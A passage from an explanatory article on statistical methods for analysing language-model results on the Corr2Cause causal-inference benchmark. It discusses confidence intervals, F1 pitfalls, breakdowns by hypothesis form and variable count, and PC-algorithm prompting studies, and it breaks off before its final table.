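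Recall has the same weakness because it is calculated only from the yes items. If a model finds all three yes items in a group, its recall is 100%, but the Wilson interval starts at 44%. F1 needs a different method because it is not a simple average of marks. In the invented group of 100 items from the F1 definition, the F1 score of 55% has an approximate 95% interval of 37% to 72%. The accuracy of 80% on the same group has an interval of 71% to 87%, less than half as wide. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova also recommend a Bayesian interval for F1, because the approximation is unreliable with little data.

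### Groups with only one correct answer

In Corr2Cause, the answer to all the two-variable items and all 72 four-variable test items is no, so a program that always answers no scores 100% on both groups. A perfect score on either group could come from sound reasoning, a habit of answering no, or great caution about causal claims.

F1 isn't useful for a group with no yes items, because the number of correct yes answers is always zero. A model that gives even one wrong yes gets an F1 of zero, even if it answered 71 of 72 items correctly. If it never answers yes, its F1 is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Evaluation software often reports this as 0, so a perfect model and a very poor one can get the same F1.

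These zeros can distort an average over groups. On a test with five sizes, two of which have no yes items, a perfect model would average an F1 of 60% if the software printed 0 for the undefined scores. On a chart, its curve would jump between 0 and 100%.

When the correct answer to every item in a group is no, the false-positive rate is the only meaningful measure of these. Evaluators should leave recall and F1 blank for such a group, not set them to zero. If a model gives no wrong yes answers on the 72 four-variable items, the Wilson interval for its false-positive rate is 0 to 5%. The same result on the six two-variable items gives an interval of 0 to 39%. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) omits sizes two to four from its chart of F1 by number of variables because these groups have at most three yes items.

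Merging groups makes F1 defined but hides the differences between sizes. If an evaluator merged sizes two to four, the recall of the merged group would depend entirely on its few three-variable yes items. It is better to generate more items and include a fixed number of yes and no answers at each size. This is impossible at N = 2, where no causal claim follows from the correlations, so every answer in that group will be no.

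### Mixed hypothesis forms

A split by N alone can also mislead if some hypothesis forms are harder than others and their proportions change with N. In the first invented example, a model correctly answers 90% of direct-cause items and 50% of common-effect items, with either three or six variables. Most three-variable items are about direct causes and most six-variable items are about common effects, so the model's overall accuracy is lower with six variables.

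| Hypothesis form | N = 3 | N = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Common effect | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All items | 82 of 100 (82%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

The bottom row shows a fall of 24 points, but the number of variables has no effect on either form. In the second example, the proportions shift the other way and hide a real decline.

| Hypothesis form | N = 3 | N = 6 |
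|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 18 of 20 (90%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Common effect | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All items | 58 of 100 (58%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

Accuracy drops by 25 points on direct causes and 20 points on common effects, but the overall score stays the same. In more extreme cases, known as Simpson's paradox, the overall score moves in the opposite direction from every subgroup's score.

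**Cross-tabulation** shows the score for every combination of form and size, as these tables do. It is the simplest remedy and reveals the problem immediately, but each cell needs enough items.

**Reweighting** keeps each form's weight the same at every size. If both forms count equally, the first example averages 70% at both sizes, and the second falls from 70% to 47.5%. The weights affect the result, so an evaluator should state them. The weighted average also depends heavily on the smallest cells, which here have only 20 items.

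**Regression** estimates the effects of form and size together. A logistic regression predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, where the odds are p/(1 − p):

log odds = a + b × form + c × size + d × form × size

Here form is 0 for a common effect and 1 for a direct cause, and size is 0 for three variables and 1 for six. The coefficient c is the effect of size on common-effect items, and c + d is its effect on direct-cause items. The last term, d, is the interaction. Without it, the drop in log odds from extra variables would have to be the same for both forms.

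In the first example, c and d are both zero. In the second, c is −0.85 and d is −0.73, so the log odds fall further for direct causes. The data show a decline with size, but the approximate 95% interval for d runs from −2.6 to 1.1, so they can't establish whether the decline differs between the forms. Detecting such a difference usually takes far more items than detecting a decline.

When there are more forms and sizes, regression can also reduce the number of quantities to estimate. A full table of six forms and five sizes has 30 scores, while a regression with a starting level and a slope for each form needs only 12. But a constant slope would smooth out a collapse in accuracy, so an evaluator looking for one should let the regression estimate each size separately.

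NIST recommends a version called a generalized linear mixed model, which also estimates the difficulty of each question. The agency applied it to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. A label that seems to measure complexity may therefore explain little about which questions models get wrong.

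Corr2Cause avoids part of the mixing problem because its program generates all six forms of claim for every pair, which keeps the forms in equal proportions at each size in the full dataset. But the mix of forms among the yes items still changes with N. Some yes items are about indirect causes when N is 4 or more, but none of the three yes items at N = 3 are. A model that is poor at recognizing indirect causes could therefore lose recall as N grows, even if it handled each form equally well at every size. Recall needs to be broken down by form as well as by N.

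### Repeated runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same item differently in another run. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Sun and colleagues ran one prompt three times on Corr2Cause with Qwen3.5-27B, and F1 on six-variable items ranged from 69.2% to 76.2%.

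Miller separates two sources of uncertainty. With n items and K answers to each, the squared standard error is:

(V + W/K) / n

V is the variance between items in the probability of a correct answer, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same item. More runs per item reduce only the contribution of W to the total variance. In Miller's example, the probabilities of a correct answer are evenly spread from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Going from one run to two cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten runs on six items are therefore not equivalent to one run on 60 items. An evaluator should average the runs for each item before calculating the standard error.

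Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls it, unless the aim is to study the model at that lower temperature. Lowering it changes the model's behavior and can increase the variance between items.

Repeated runs also show whether a model fails the same items each time. A model that scores 50% on six-variable items might solve the same half every time, or it might have an even chance on each item. NIST found a similar contrast between two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question more consistently than on problems about logical validity, and their accuracy varied more from question to question.

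Ignoring such details can make results look much more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The correct margins would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, an evaluator can compare them item by item, which removes much of the noise because hard items tend to be hard for both models. McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one of the models got right. If the models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one that got such an item right.

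Sun and colleagues used the test to compare two ways of prompting Qwen3.5-27B on the 1,162 Corr2Cause test items. In one, the model received instructions for the PC algorithm and answered directly. In the other, it wrote a summary graph in a fixed format before answering. They repeated the comparison with three random seeds, which are numbers that set the randomness of a run. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the two methods were equally accurate.

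| Seed | Only the graph method correct | Only the direct method correct | Gain in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 60 | 19 | 3.5 | 0.0000042 |
| 52 | 32 | 22 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 62 | 49 | 21 | 2.4 | 0.0011 |

The graph method did better in every run, but for seed 52 the difference could easily be due to chance. A researcher with only that run might have concluded that the method made no difference, and one with only the first run would have overestimated the gain. Pairing also made the estimates more precise. For seed 62, it reduced the 95% margin of error on the gain from about 1.8 points to 1.4.

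In small groups, McNemar's test often cannot detect a difference. With five items that only one of the two models got right, even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The smallest split that reaches significance is 6–0. Arawjo prefers a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and so gives smaller p-values. Both versions assume that items are independent, so their p-values can be too small when items share premises.

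The test also doesn't work for comparing one model's accuracy at three variables with its accuracy at six, because the items are different. That comparison needs an interval for the difference between two separate groups. An evaluator can check whether one model's lead over another grows with N by calculating the paired difference at each size and comparing the results. For three or more language models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach with mixed-effects models, which can account for shared items and clusters of related items.

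### What a breakdown should report

- The number of items, yes items and distinct premises in each group.
- Recall and the false-positive rate with confidence intervals, and the positive share beside any F1.
- The score that always answering yes or always answering no would get in each group.
- Results for each combination of hypothesis form and N, with the weights behind any average.
- The number of runs, the variation between them, and the model's settings.
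- For two models, the number of items that only one of them got right, in each direction.
- The number of groups examined, and which ones the researchers chose in advance.

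## Results split by the form of the hypothesis

In 2023, Jin and colleagues broke down the scores of their best model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, by hypothesis form. The model is a small text classifier based on a 2019 design. It had already learned from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Corr2Cause items, it reached an F1 of 94.74% on the test set. Its F1 fell to 67.87% on a copy of the test in which the variables were renamed by reversing the alphabet.

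The paper gives only percentages for each form, but the counts can be worked out from them. For example, recall on ancestor claims was 93.94% before renaming and 30.30% after, which fits 31 and 10 of 33 yes items. The counts for all six forms add up to 342 yes items and reproduce both overall scores.

| Form | F1, original (%) | F1, renamed (%) | Yes items | Found, original | Found, renamed | 95% interval for recall, renamed |
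|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 96.18 | 74.80 | 65 | 63 | 46 | 59% to 80% |
| Child | 95.73 | 73.39 | 58 | 56 | 40 | 56% to 79% |
| Ancestor | 93.94 | 45.45 | 33 | 31 | 10 | 17% to 47% |
| Descendant | 96.55 | 29.41 | 28 | 28 | 5 | 8% to 36% |
| Collider (common effect) | 92.19 | 70.70 | 121 | 118 | 81 | 58% to 75% |
| Confounder (common cause) | 98.67 | 70.42 | 37 | 37 | 25 | 51% to 80% |

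After renaming, the model still found about two thirds of the yes items in four of the forms. It found far fewer in the ancestor and descendant forms, both of which claim an indirect cause. Those two groups are small, but their intervals don't overlap with those of the other four.

These results come from version 1.0 of the dataset, in which most claims appear twice. If only half the items in the common-cause group are independent, its interval widens to between 45% and 84% and slightly overlaps the interval for ancestor claims, but the gap is still too large to put down to chance. Because of the duplicates, the parent and child rows also cover mostly the same claims, as do the ancestor and descendant rows, so the small differences within each pair mean little.

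The model had learned something partly tied to the letters A to F, since a model that worked out the graph from the premise would have answered the renamed items as before. But it had not simply memorized answers, because in the four forms that held up better, its false-positive rate after renaming was only 3% to 11%, so it could still tell many yes items from no items.

On indirect causes, it almost stopped answering yes. It gave 17 yes answers to 750 such claims, and 15 of them were right.

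### Cues in the wording

Scores on the indirect forms may have suffered most because of accidental clues in the templates. The ten strongest clues that Jin and colleagues list all come from the ancestor and descendant templates, and all are associated with the answer "no". Six include a variable's letter, such as "A causes something" and "for D but".

Renaming removes the cues that depend on letters but leaves the phrases "a cause for" and "a direct one". A model that had used particular letters to recognize the exceptions would have only those phrases left, and they favor the answer "no". This fits the fall in recall, but the researchers didn't test it directly, for example by changing one phrase at a time. A model that guessed the most common answer when unsure would behave similarly, since only 8% of the indirect claims are true.

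In a separate test, they kept the letters and replaced each hypothesis with its second wording. All 17 of their fine-tuned models lost accuracy on both tests. The table shows F1 scores for five of them.

| Fine-tuned model | Original (%) | Second wording (%) | Renamed variables (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 69.29 | 61.13 | 35.20 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.92 | 52.24 | 49.47 |
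| GPT2-Large | 94.29 | 55.95 | 31.99 |
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |

The models that did best on the original items tended to do worse on the second wording. The four with an original F1 above 94% averaged 57% on the second wording, while the six below 86% averaged 63%. Some of the gains from fine-tuning therefore seem to have come from learning the templates more closely. The paper doesn't split the results for the second wording by form, so we can't tell whether indirect causes were again the main problem.

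Models not fine-tuned on Corr2Cause are much less sensitive to these changes. Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B instructions for the PC algorithm and measured an F1 of 73.0% on the original items, 72.3% with renamed variables and 75.4% with the second wording. Each score comes from a single run, and the differences are smaller than those between repeated runs of the same prompt. Sgouritsa and colleagues instead changed the worked examples in their prompts, so that the letters or wording no longer matched the test items. PaLM 2's score didn't fall with the changed letters and fell only slightly with the changed wording.

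### Answering without the premise

To check whether the wording of hypotheses contains clues to the answers, researchers often train a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes this check, called a hypothesis-only baseline. If the classifier does better than always guessing the most common label, the hypotheses must contain such clues.

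*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) compares models that read only the hypothesis with models that read both the premise and the hypothesis. The hypothesis-only models did much worse, so the paper concludes that the hypotheses in its dataset contain no clues to the correct label. But that comparison only shows that the premise helps. Such clues are ruled out only if the hypothesis-only models also do no better than guessing.

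The choice of measure also affects whether knowing the form of a hypothesis can improve a program's score. On Corr2Cause, "no" is the most common answer for all six forms, so a program that knows only the form gets its best accuracy by always answering no. Knowing the form can still raise its F1, because 32% of common-effect claims in the 2,246-item test set are true, compared with 7% to 17% of the claims in each other form. A program that answered yes to every common-effect claim and no to everything else would find 121 of the 342 true claims and wrongly answer yes to 252 false ones, for an F1 of 33.8%.

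That is higher than the F1 of any of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested without fine-tuning. The best of them, BART MNLI, scored 33.38%. Its reported precision and recall imply that it gave 383 yes answers, of which 121 were right. The program would give 373, of which 121 would also be right. BART MNLI may have been doing almost the same thing as the program, although the paper doesn't give the model's results by form.

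The paper does give them for GPT-4, as it was in April 2023. The false-positive rates below follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Form | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0% | 0% |
| Child | 0% | 0% |
| Ancestor | 30% | 6% |
| Descendant | 61% | 23% |
| Collider (common effect) | 82% | 91% |
| Confounder (common cause) | 100% | 85% |

GPT-4 never accepted a claim that one variable directly causes another, but it accepted nearly nine in ten common-effect and common-cause claims. This pattern is consistent with applying the warning that correlation doesn't imply causation, which is a reason to doubt "A directly causes B" and to suspect that a third variable may be involved. GPT-4 may therefore have accepted claims that could be true, although the task was to accept only those that must be true.

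GPT-4's highest F1 for any form was 44.1%, on common effects, but always answering yes would have scored 49.0% there. It was more likely to accept a false common-effect claim than a true one.

The split also helps explain GPT-4's overall balanced accuracy of about 58%. If GPT-4 had given the same number of yes answers within each form but chosen the items at random, its balanced accuracy would still have been about 55%. Most of its small lead over a constant answer, which scores 50%, therefore came from the form of the claim rather than the premise.

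### Why some forms should be harder

Once a solver has the summary graph, a direct cause is the easiest claim to check, because the answer depends on a single arrow.

An indirect cause requires a path of arrows in every graph of the class, and the path doesn't have to be the same one each time. Suppose that B and C are independent given A, that A and D are independent given B and C together, and that there are no other independencies among the four variables. The PC algorithm finds the arrows B → D and C → D but leaves A — B and A — C without a direction. The class has three graphs:

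| Directions of the two open lines | How A causes D |
|---|---|
| A → B and A → C | through B and through C |
| B → A and A → C | through C |
| C → A and A → B | through B |

The remaining combination, B → A ← C, would make A a collider, which the premise rules out. A therefore causes D indirectly in all three graphs, so the correct answer is yes. But the summary graph has no path of arrows from A to D, so a solver who only followed its arrows would answer no. Sun and colleagues warn the model against this mistake in their instructions for reading its graph, telling it to go through the possible cases instead of answering no as soon as a direction is unknown.

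A common effect requires a search over the other N − 2 variables. To answer yes, the solver has to find one that both variables cause, and to answer no, it has to rule out all of them. One five-variable test item asks whether A and C have a common effect. The summary graph has the arrows A → C, B → C, A → E, B → E, A → D and C → D. The search has three candidates:

- B is a cause of C, not an effect.
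- E is an effect of A but has no connection to C.
- D has arrows from both A and C, so the answer is yes.

Both arrows into D come from the last step of the PC algorithm, after it has found the colliders at C and E. A solver who stopped at those colliders would miss the arrows into D. When Qwen3.5-27B answered directly, it wrote 47,000 characters of working, wrongly removed the line between A and D, and answered "no". It answered correctly when it wrote down the graph first.

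The results partly fit this analysis. Of the six forms, common effects had the lowest F1 for the fine-tuned RoBERTa model, and Roy and Parbhoo found them the hardest form for all six models they tested with their own method. F1 understates the gap. RoBERTa found almost all the yes items for both common effects and common causes, but its false-positive rate was 6.7% for common effects and 0.3% for common causes. If common-effect claims were true as rarely as common-cause claims, the same error rates would give common effects an F1 of about 75% instead of 92%.

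But common-cause hypotheses require the same kind of search, and they had the highest F1. This is probably because correlations seldom establish a common cause. The pattern A ← C → B implies the same independencies as a chain, so both of its arrows need support from elsewhere in the graph. A model can therefore do well on common-cause claims by rarely answering yes. The same approach is more likely to produce errors on common-effect claims, about a third of which are true.

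### A split with only small differences

Sgouritsa and colleagues divided PaLM 2's answers into four groups by the expression in the hypothesis and found no large differences among them. The model did somewhat better on direct causes and common effects than on indirect causes and common causes. The result for common effects is the opposite of RoBERTa's on the original items.

One reason may be that they didn't fine-tune PaLM 2 on Corr2Cause, so it couldn't learn which phrases go with which answers. Their prompts also had the model work out the graph before it saw the claim. An error in the graph can then affect claims of any form, which should make the groups more alike.

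Merging six forms into four groups is unlikely to have hidden a weakness like RoBERTa's, because the two forms whose scores fell most after renaming would be in the same group. But merging can hide the effect of wording. GPT-4 accepted 9% of indirect claims in the ancestor wording and 26% in the descendant wording, although the two wordings mean the same thing under the definitions.

**The share of positive examples in each group may account for the remaining differences.** PaLM 2's overall F1 of 64% and accuracy of 88.7% imply a recall of about 66% and a false-positive rate of about 7%. The table shows what PaLM 2's F1 would be in each group if both rates were the same in every group.

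| Group | Positive share | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 32% | 73% |
| Direct cause | 16% | 65% |
| Common cause | 10% | 57% |
| Indirect cause | 8% | 53% |

PaLM 2 did better on the two groups with the highest expected F1. The mix of answers alone could explain this advantage, even if the model handled every form equally well.

### Other logic tests

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also splits results by logical form, using inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Each template has a fixed form, either valid or invalid. The score depends on the first word or word fragment of the model's answer, so the model cannot write out its working first. Accuracy was 74.3% on the valid step from "probably" to "might" but 44.7% on the invalid step from "might" to "probably". A version of modus ponens, which goes from "if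 A then B" and "A" to "B", scored 69.5%. A version of modus tollens, which goes from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A", scored 54.7%.

Such differences tend to be smaller for stronger models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers reasoning from rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". Models that scored below 90% overall varied widely in their performance on forms with negation. Models above 90% generally handled negation well, although GPT-4o fell to chance or below on three forms when given no examples. Forms with more than three premises were not consistently harder for either group.

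Many models now score so high on syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two statements about categories, that their scores can differ only slightly. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six of 14 models judged validity with over 95% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 99.6%.

A low score on one form can also reflect a disagreement over which forms are valid. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) uses 9,600 syllogisms in 24 forms, all valid in traditional logic. Only 15 of the forms are valid in modern logic, because the other nine assume that the things they describe exist. For example, "all S are M" and "all M are P" imply "some S are P" only if there is at least one S. The researchers therefore report accuracy under each system separately.

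*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) tests this kind of dependence using modal logic, which deals with necessity and possibility and has several systems with different rules. For example, "necessarily P" implies "P" in some systems but not in others. Each pair of items has the same premises and conclusion but states different rules, so the correct answers are opposite. A model that ignores the rules and gives the same answer to both items gets one wrong.

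The researchers also balanced a core set of items so that the rules alone don't reveal the answer, and compared the models with a baseline given only the rules. Four of the five models scored below this baseline when they answered directly. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 4.4% to 88.1% on the same prompts with its reasoning mode on.

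## Results split by the number of variables, and which step fails

Models do worse on Corr2Cause as the number of variables (N) rises from four to six, but part of the fall in accuracy comes from the growing share of yes answers. To find out which step causes the rest, researchers have had models work through the PC algorithm in stages.

### Eight questions that follow the PC algorithm

Sgouritsa and colleagues turned the algorithm into eight fixed questions and asked them in the same order for every item. Questions 1 and 2 produce the skeleton (the lines left after applying the independencies), questions 3 to 6 find the colliders, and question 7 adds the remaining arrows. Question 8 asks whether the claim is true in the resulting graph.

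Each question comes with its own worked examples. Later prompts include earlier answers where needed, but not the reasoning behind them, which keeps the prompts short. Each item takes 16 calls to the model because the model writes its reasoning and its answer to each question in separate calls.

PaLM 2 reached an F1 of 64% with this method and 30% with ordinary chain-of-thought examples. The method also beat every other prompt on the study's four other models, although Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar note that F1 stayed below 50% for most of them.

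PaLM 2's accuracy was close to 100% with two, three or four variables and lower with five or six. A program that always answers no would show a similar drop. It would score 100% with two or four variables, where the test set has no items whose correct answer is yes, and about 94% or more with three. With five and six variables together, it would score about 83%.

PaLM 2's overall accuracy of 88.7% implies that it scored about 87% on the five- and six-variable items, only about four points above the constant answer. Its accuracy fell slightly less than the constant answer's did. The small groups can show that PaLM 2 seldom accepted a false claim, but they have too few yes items to show that it could identify true ones.

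Sgouritsa and colleagues scored only the answers to question 8, because the dataset has no correct answers for the other seven. They describe one item on which PaLM 2 built the right graph and then mistook a plain line for an arrow, but one example doesn't show how common such errors are.

### Reconstructing the skeleton

A longer thesis version of the study by Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar includes a curve that doesn't depend on the share of yes answers. The curve covers only the skeleton, which counts as correct only if every line matches. The table shows the percentage of correct skeletons for three non-reasoning models given chain-of-thought prompts.

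| Model | N = 4 | N = 5 | N = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 82 | 54 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 88 | 64 | 22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92 | 50 | 10 |

Scores on such a strict measure are bound to fall somewhat as variables are added, because a model must get 6 pairs of variables right at N = 4 and 15 at N = 6. But the models also seem to become less accurate on each pair. If errors on different pairs were independent, GPT-4o's scores would correspond to an accuracy per pair of 99.1% at N = 4, 98.0% at N = 5 and 96.0% at N = 6. For GPT-4o mini, the figures would be 98.6%, 93.3% and 85.8%.

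The prompt may have exaggerated the decline. All three of its worked examples have four variables, so the models saw no example of a larger problem, and two of the three are identical. The examples are also confusing because they list each line under only one of the two variables it connects. As a result, one example connects C to D and then lists D as having no connections.

Letting LLaMA explore several lines of reasoning and choose among them didn't help. It got 87%, 60% and 21% of skeletons right, almost the same as before. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also tried having a model check and correct its own skeleton once, but this produced no usable results.

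The error analysis suggests one reason why larger premises are harder. It covers about 100 items on which LLaMA made at least one mistake in the skeleton, and compares the pairs LLaMA got right with those it got wrong. The premises had an average of 4.13 independence statements about each pair it got right and 2.86 about each pair it got wrong. The statements about the pairs it got wrong also tended to be conditional on more variables.

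A single statement of independence is enough to remove a line from the graph, so repeating it should make no difference. LLaMA seems to have been more likely to miss an independence when the premise stated it fewer times or in a longer sentence. Both the number of variables and the shape of the graph affect how often this happens. With six variables, an independence can be conditional on as many as four other variables.

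DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model made by further training LLaMA 3.3 70B, got all of these skeletons right. Its working took 66 small steps on average and up to 135, and it repeatedly returned to the same lines.

### Four prompts and a score for each stage

For reasoning models, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar compared a single prompt that describes the whole PC algorithm with four separate prompts, for the skeleton, the colliders, the remaining arrows and the claim. A program reads the answer to each prompt and passes it to the next. The four prompts raised the F1 of all three models:

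| Model | F1, one prompt (%) | F1, four prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 48.56 | 65.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (685B) | 64.57 | 79.83 |
| o3-mini | 66.28 | 83.83 |

The reported percentages for o3-mini imply that it found 113 of the 180 yes items with one prompt and 140 with four. Its wrong yes answers fell from 48 to 14. The approximate 95% intervals for F1 are 60% to 72% with one prompt and 80% to 88% with four, so chance does not plausibly explain the gain.

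The gain could also come from the models writing out more reasoning. With four prompts, o3-mini used about 11,000 tokens per item instead of 4,000, and the larger DeepSeek model used more than 25,000 instead of 8,000. Testing a single prompt with a similar amount of reasoning would show how much of the gain comes from splitting the task.

Some items also seem to be missing from the scores. The percentages for the larger DeepSeek model fit a total of about 1,130 items with one prompt and 1,114 with four, instead of the full 1,162. Those for DeepSeek-R1-70B with four prompts fit a total of only about 950. If the models gave no readable answer on the missing items, the scores are too high.

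Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also report an F1 for each stage:

| Model | Skeleton | Colliders | Remaining arrows | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (685B) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The scores fall at every stage. The largest drop for each model is at the claim, but the table doesn't establish that judging the claim is the hardest step.

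Errors can carry over from one stage to the next. For the two larger models, the score for the claim equals the F1 of the whole four-prompt method, so it includes the effects of any mistakes in the graph. But the thesis refers to these scores when describing how each stage was tested in isolation during prompt development, so it is unclear whether the earlier stages received correct input. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the score of 0.58 doesn't match the overall F1 of 65.33%.

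The scores also use different units. Those for the earlier stages count parts of a graph, most of which are easy to get right. The score for the claim counts yes answers, and yes is the correct answer for only about 15% of items. One wrong arrow barely lowers the F1 of a graph with ten lines, but it can change the answers to several claims. Because the scores combine all values of N, they can't show whether the weakest stage changes as N grows.

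### Writing the graph before answering

Sun and colleagues used two prompts instead of four. In response to the first, the model works through the PC algorithm and then fills in a form that lists:

- the variables
- the skeleton
- each unconnected pair, with the variables that make the two independent
- the colliders
- the arrows
- the lines that have no direction

Together these make up the summary graph. The second prompt gives the completed form back to the model, with instructions to check the claim against it. No outside program solves any part of the problem, but for most models the software keeps the form in the required format.

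Over three runs, Qwen3.5-27B averaged an F1 of 77.5% when it answered directly from instructions for the PC algorithm and 86.5% when it wrote the graph first. Almost all of the gain came from identifying more of the true claims. Average recall rose from 71.7% to 86.5%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 2.5%.

Writing the graph raised F1 by 5.2 points at N = 5 and 11.9 points at N = 6. With the graph, F1 at N = 6 stayed between 83.2% and 84.7% in all three runs, a much narrower range than with direct answers. The direct method gave inconsistent answers across the three runs to 111 items, all with at least five variables. Of these, 79 had six variables and 67 were yes items. Writing the graph reduced the number of inconsistent items to 48.

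These results suggest that the graph helps most on problems with the most variables. The difference between the gains at N = 5 and N = 6 is less certain than the gains themselves, because the test set probably has only about 70 yes items at N = 5. The gain was also larger at N = 6 on the copies of the test with renamed variables and reworded claims, but those copies use the same graphs, so they are not independent confirmation.

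The benefit varied between models. F1 rose from 39.2% to 59.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-4-31B both started at 85.4% and improved only to 88.6% and 87.4%, respectively.

In the prose control, Sun and colleagues had the model write its analysis as ordinary text and then answer, to check whether a second prompt alone would help. The table compares single runs of Qwen3.5-27B on the 1,162 test items.

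| Method | F1 (%) | Yes items missed | Wrong yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 73.0 | 61 | 27 |
| Prose analysis, then answer | 67.6 | 52 | 71 |
| Graph, then answer | 86.4 | 28 | 20 |

The prose method did worse than answering directly, so an extra prompt doesn't explain the gain. But the comparison between prose and a graph is flawed because the instructions for the direct and prose methods leave out a condition. They tell the model to mark a collider whenever two unconnected variables both have a line to a third, without checking that the third is not among the variables that make the other two independent.

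For example, suppose A and C are independent given B, and the skeleton is A — B — C. Someone following the incomplete rule would draw A → B ← C and wrongly accept "A directly causes B". The graph method's instructions include the missing condition, so some of the 71 wrong yes answers may come from the incomplete rule rather than from the use of prose.

Another control suggests that the corrected rule is not enough by itself. Qwen3.6-27B received the graph method's instructions but answered directly, without filling in the form. Its F1 was 74.5%, compared with 75.9% with the usual direct method and 85.7% when it wrote the graph.

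Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the graph method one at a time. F1 fell to 36.2% without the PC instructions, to 72.0% without free working before the form, and to 76.9% without the enforced format. Enforcing the format mainly ensured that there was a graph to read. It raised the share of items with a usable graph from 74.5% to 97.2%, but about 80% of the usable graphs were valid in both cases.

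The amount of reasoning can matter as much as the format. When Sun and colleagues forced GPT-5.4-mini to fill in the form, its median reasoning on six-variable items shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 800, and more than half of its graphs had no arrows. Its overall F1 was 74.7%, nearly 11 points below its score for direct answers. When they instead asked for the form in the prompt, the longer reasoning returned. A newer model, GPT-5.6, did equally well with either method.

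### Building the graph or reading it

Sun and colleagues replaced the model's graphs with correct ones, which a conventional program computed from the premises, to separate mistakes in building the graph from mistakes in reading it. They did this for 128 items in each of three runs. An item with no usable graph counted as an error.

| Run | Items with no usable graph | Errors with the model's graph | Errors with the correct graph |
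|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| Seed 52 | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Seed 62 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 42 | 13 |

Supplying correct graphs removed 29 of the 42 errors, which supports the conclusion that most errors arise in building the graph. However, in 27 of the 42, the model had produced no usable graph, which is different from misunderstanding the premise. Length may be one cause, because the prompt and output had to fit within 32,768 tokens.

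On items where the model did produce a usable graph, however, it made 15 errors with its own graphs and 10 with the correct ones. All of the improvement came from one run. On these items, reading the graph therefore caused at least as many errors as building it.

A full run of 1,162 items gave similar results. The model produced 945 valid graphs, meaning graphs that could be the summary graph of some equivalence class, though not necessarily the right one. Of these, 15 implied the wrong answer to the claim. In 12 cases, the model's answer disagreed with its own graph. Each kind of error affected less than 2% of the valid graphs.

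A graph can contain mistakes and still lead to the right answer, because each claim is about only one pair of variables. In a separate check, 76% of the model's graphs matched the correct one exactly, and the model answered 97.2% of those items correctly. It still answered 91.1% of items correctly when its graph was internally inconsistent.

The model also used the graph when it answered. For 192 items, Sun and colleagues gave it the claim and a graph but not the premise. The model changed its answer in 173 cases when they replaced the correct graph with another valid one that reversed the correct answer, and in two cases when they just reordered the parts of the correct graph.

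Qwen3.5-27B rarely misread a valid graph, and the lower score for the claim in the four-prompt study includes errors from earlier stages. The falling stage scores for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 therefore seem to be weaker evidence that these models struggle with the final judgement. But the two studies tested different models, and neither gives separate figures for errors in building and reading the graph at each value of N.

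In other tasks, reading the graph can be the harder step. On CLUTRR, the test of family relationships, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write the relations in a story as a graph and then use it to work out how two people were related. It got at most 22% right, compared with 55% to 71% when it wrote the facts as prose. Even with correct graphs it reached only 34%, so building better graphs would not have been enough to match the prose scores.

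### Seven and eight variables

Sun and colleagues also ran small tests with seven and eight variables. One used random graphs, and the others used parts of ALARM and ASIA, two well-known example networks from medicine, with letters in place of the variable names. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B, and its first row gives the average over the three standard runs. The false-positive rates follow from the reported precision and recall.

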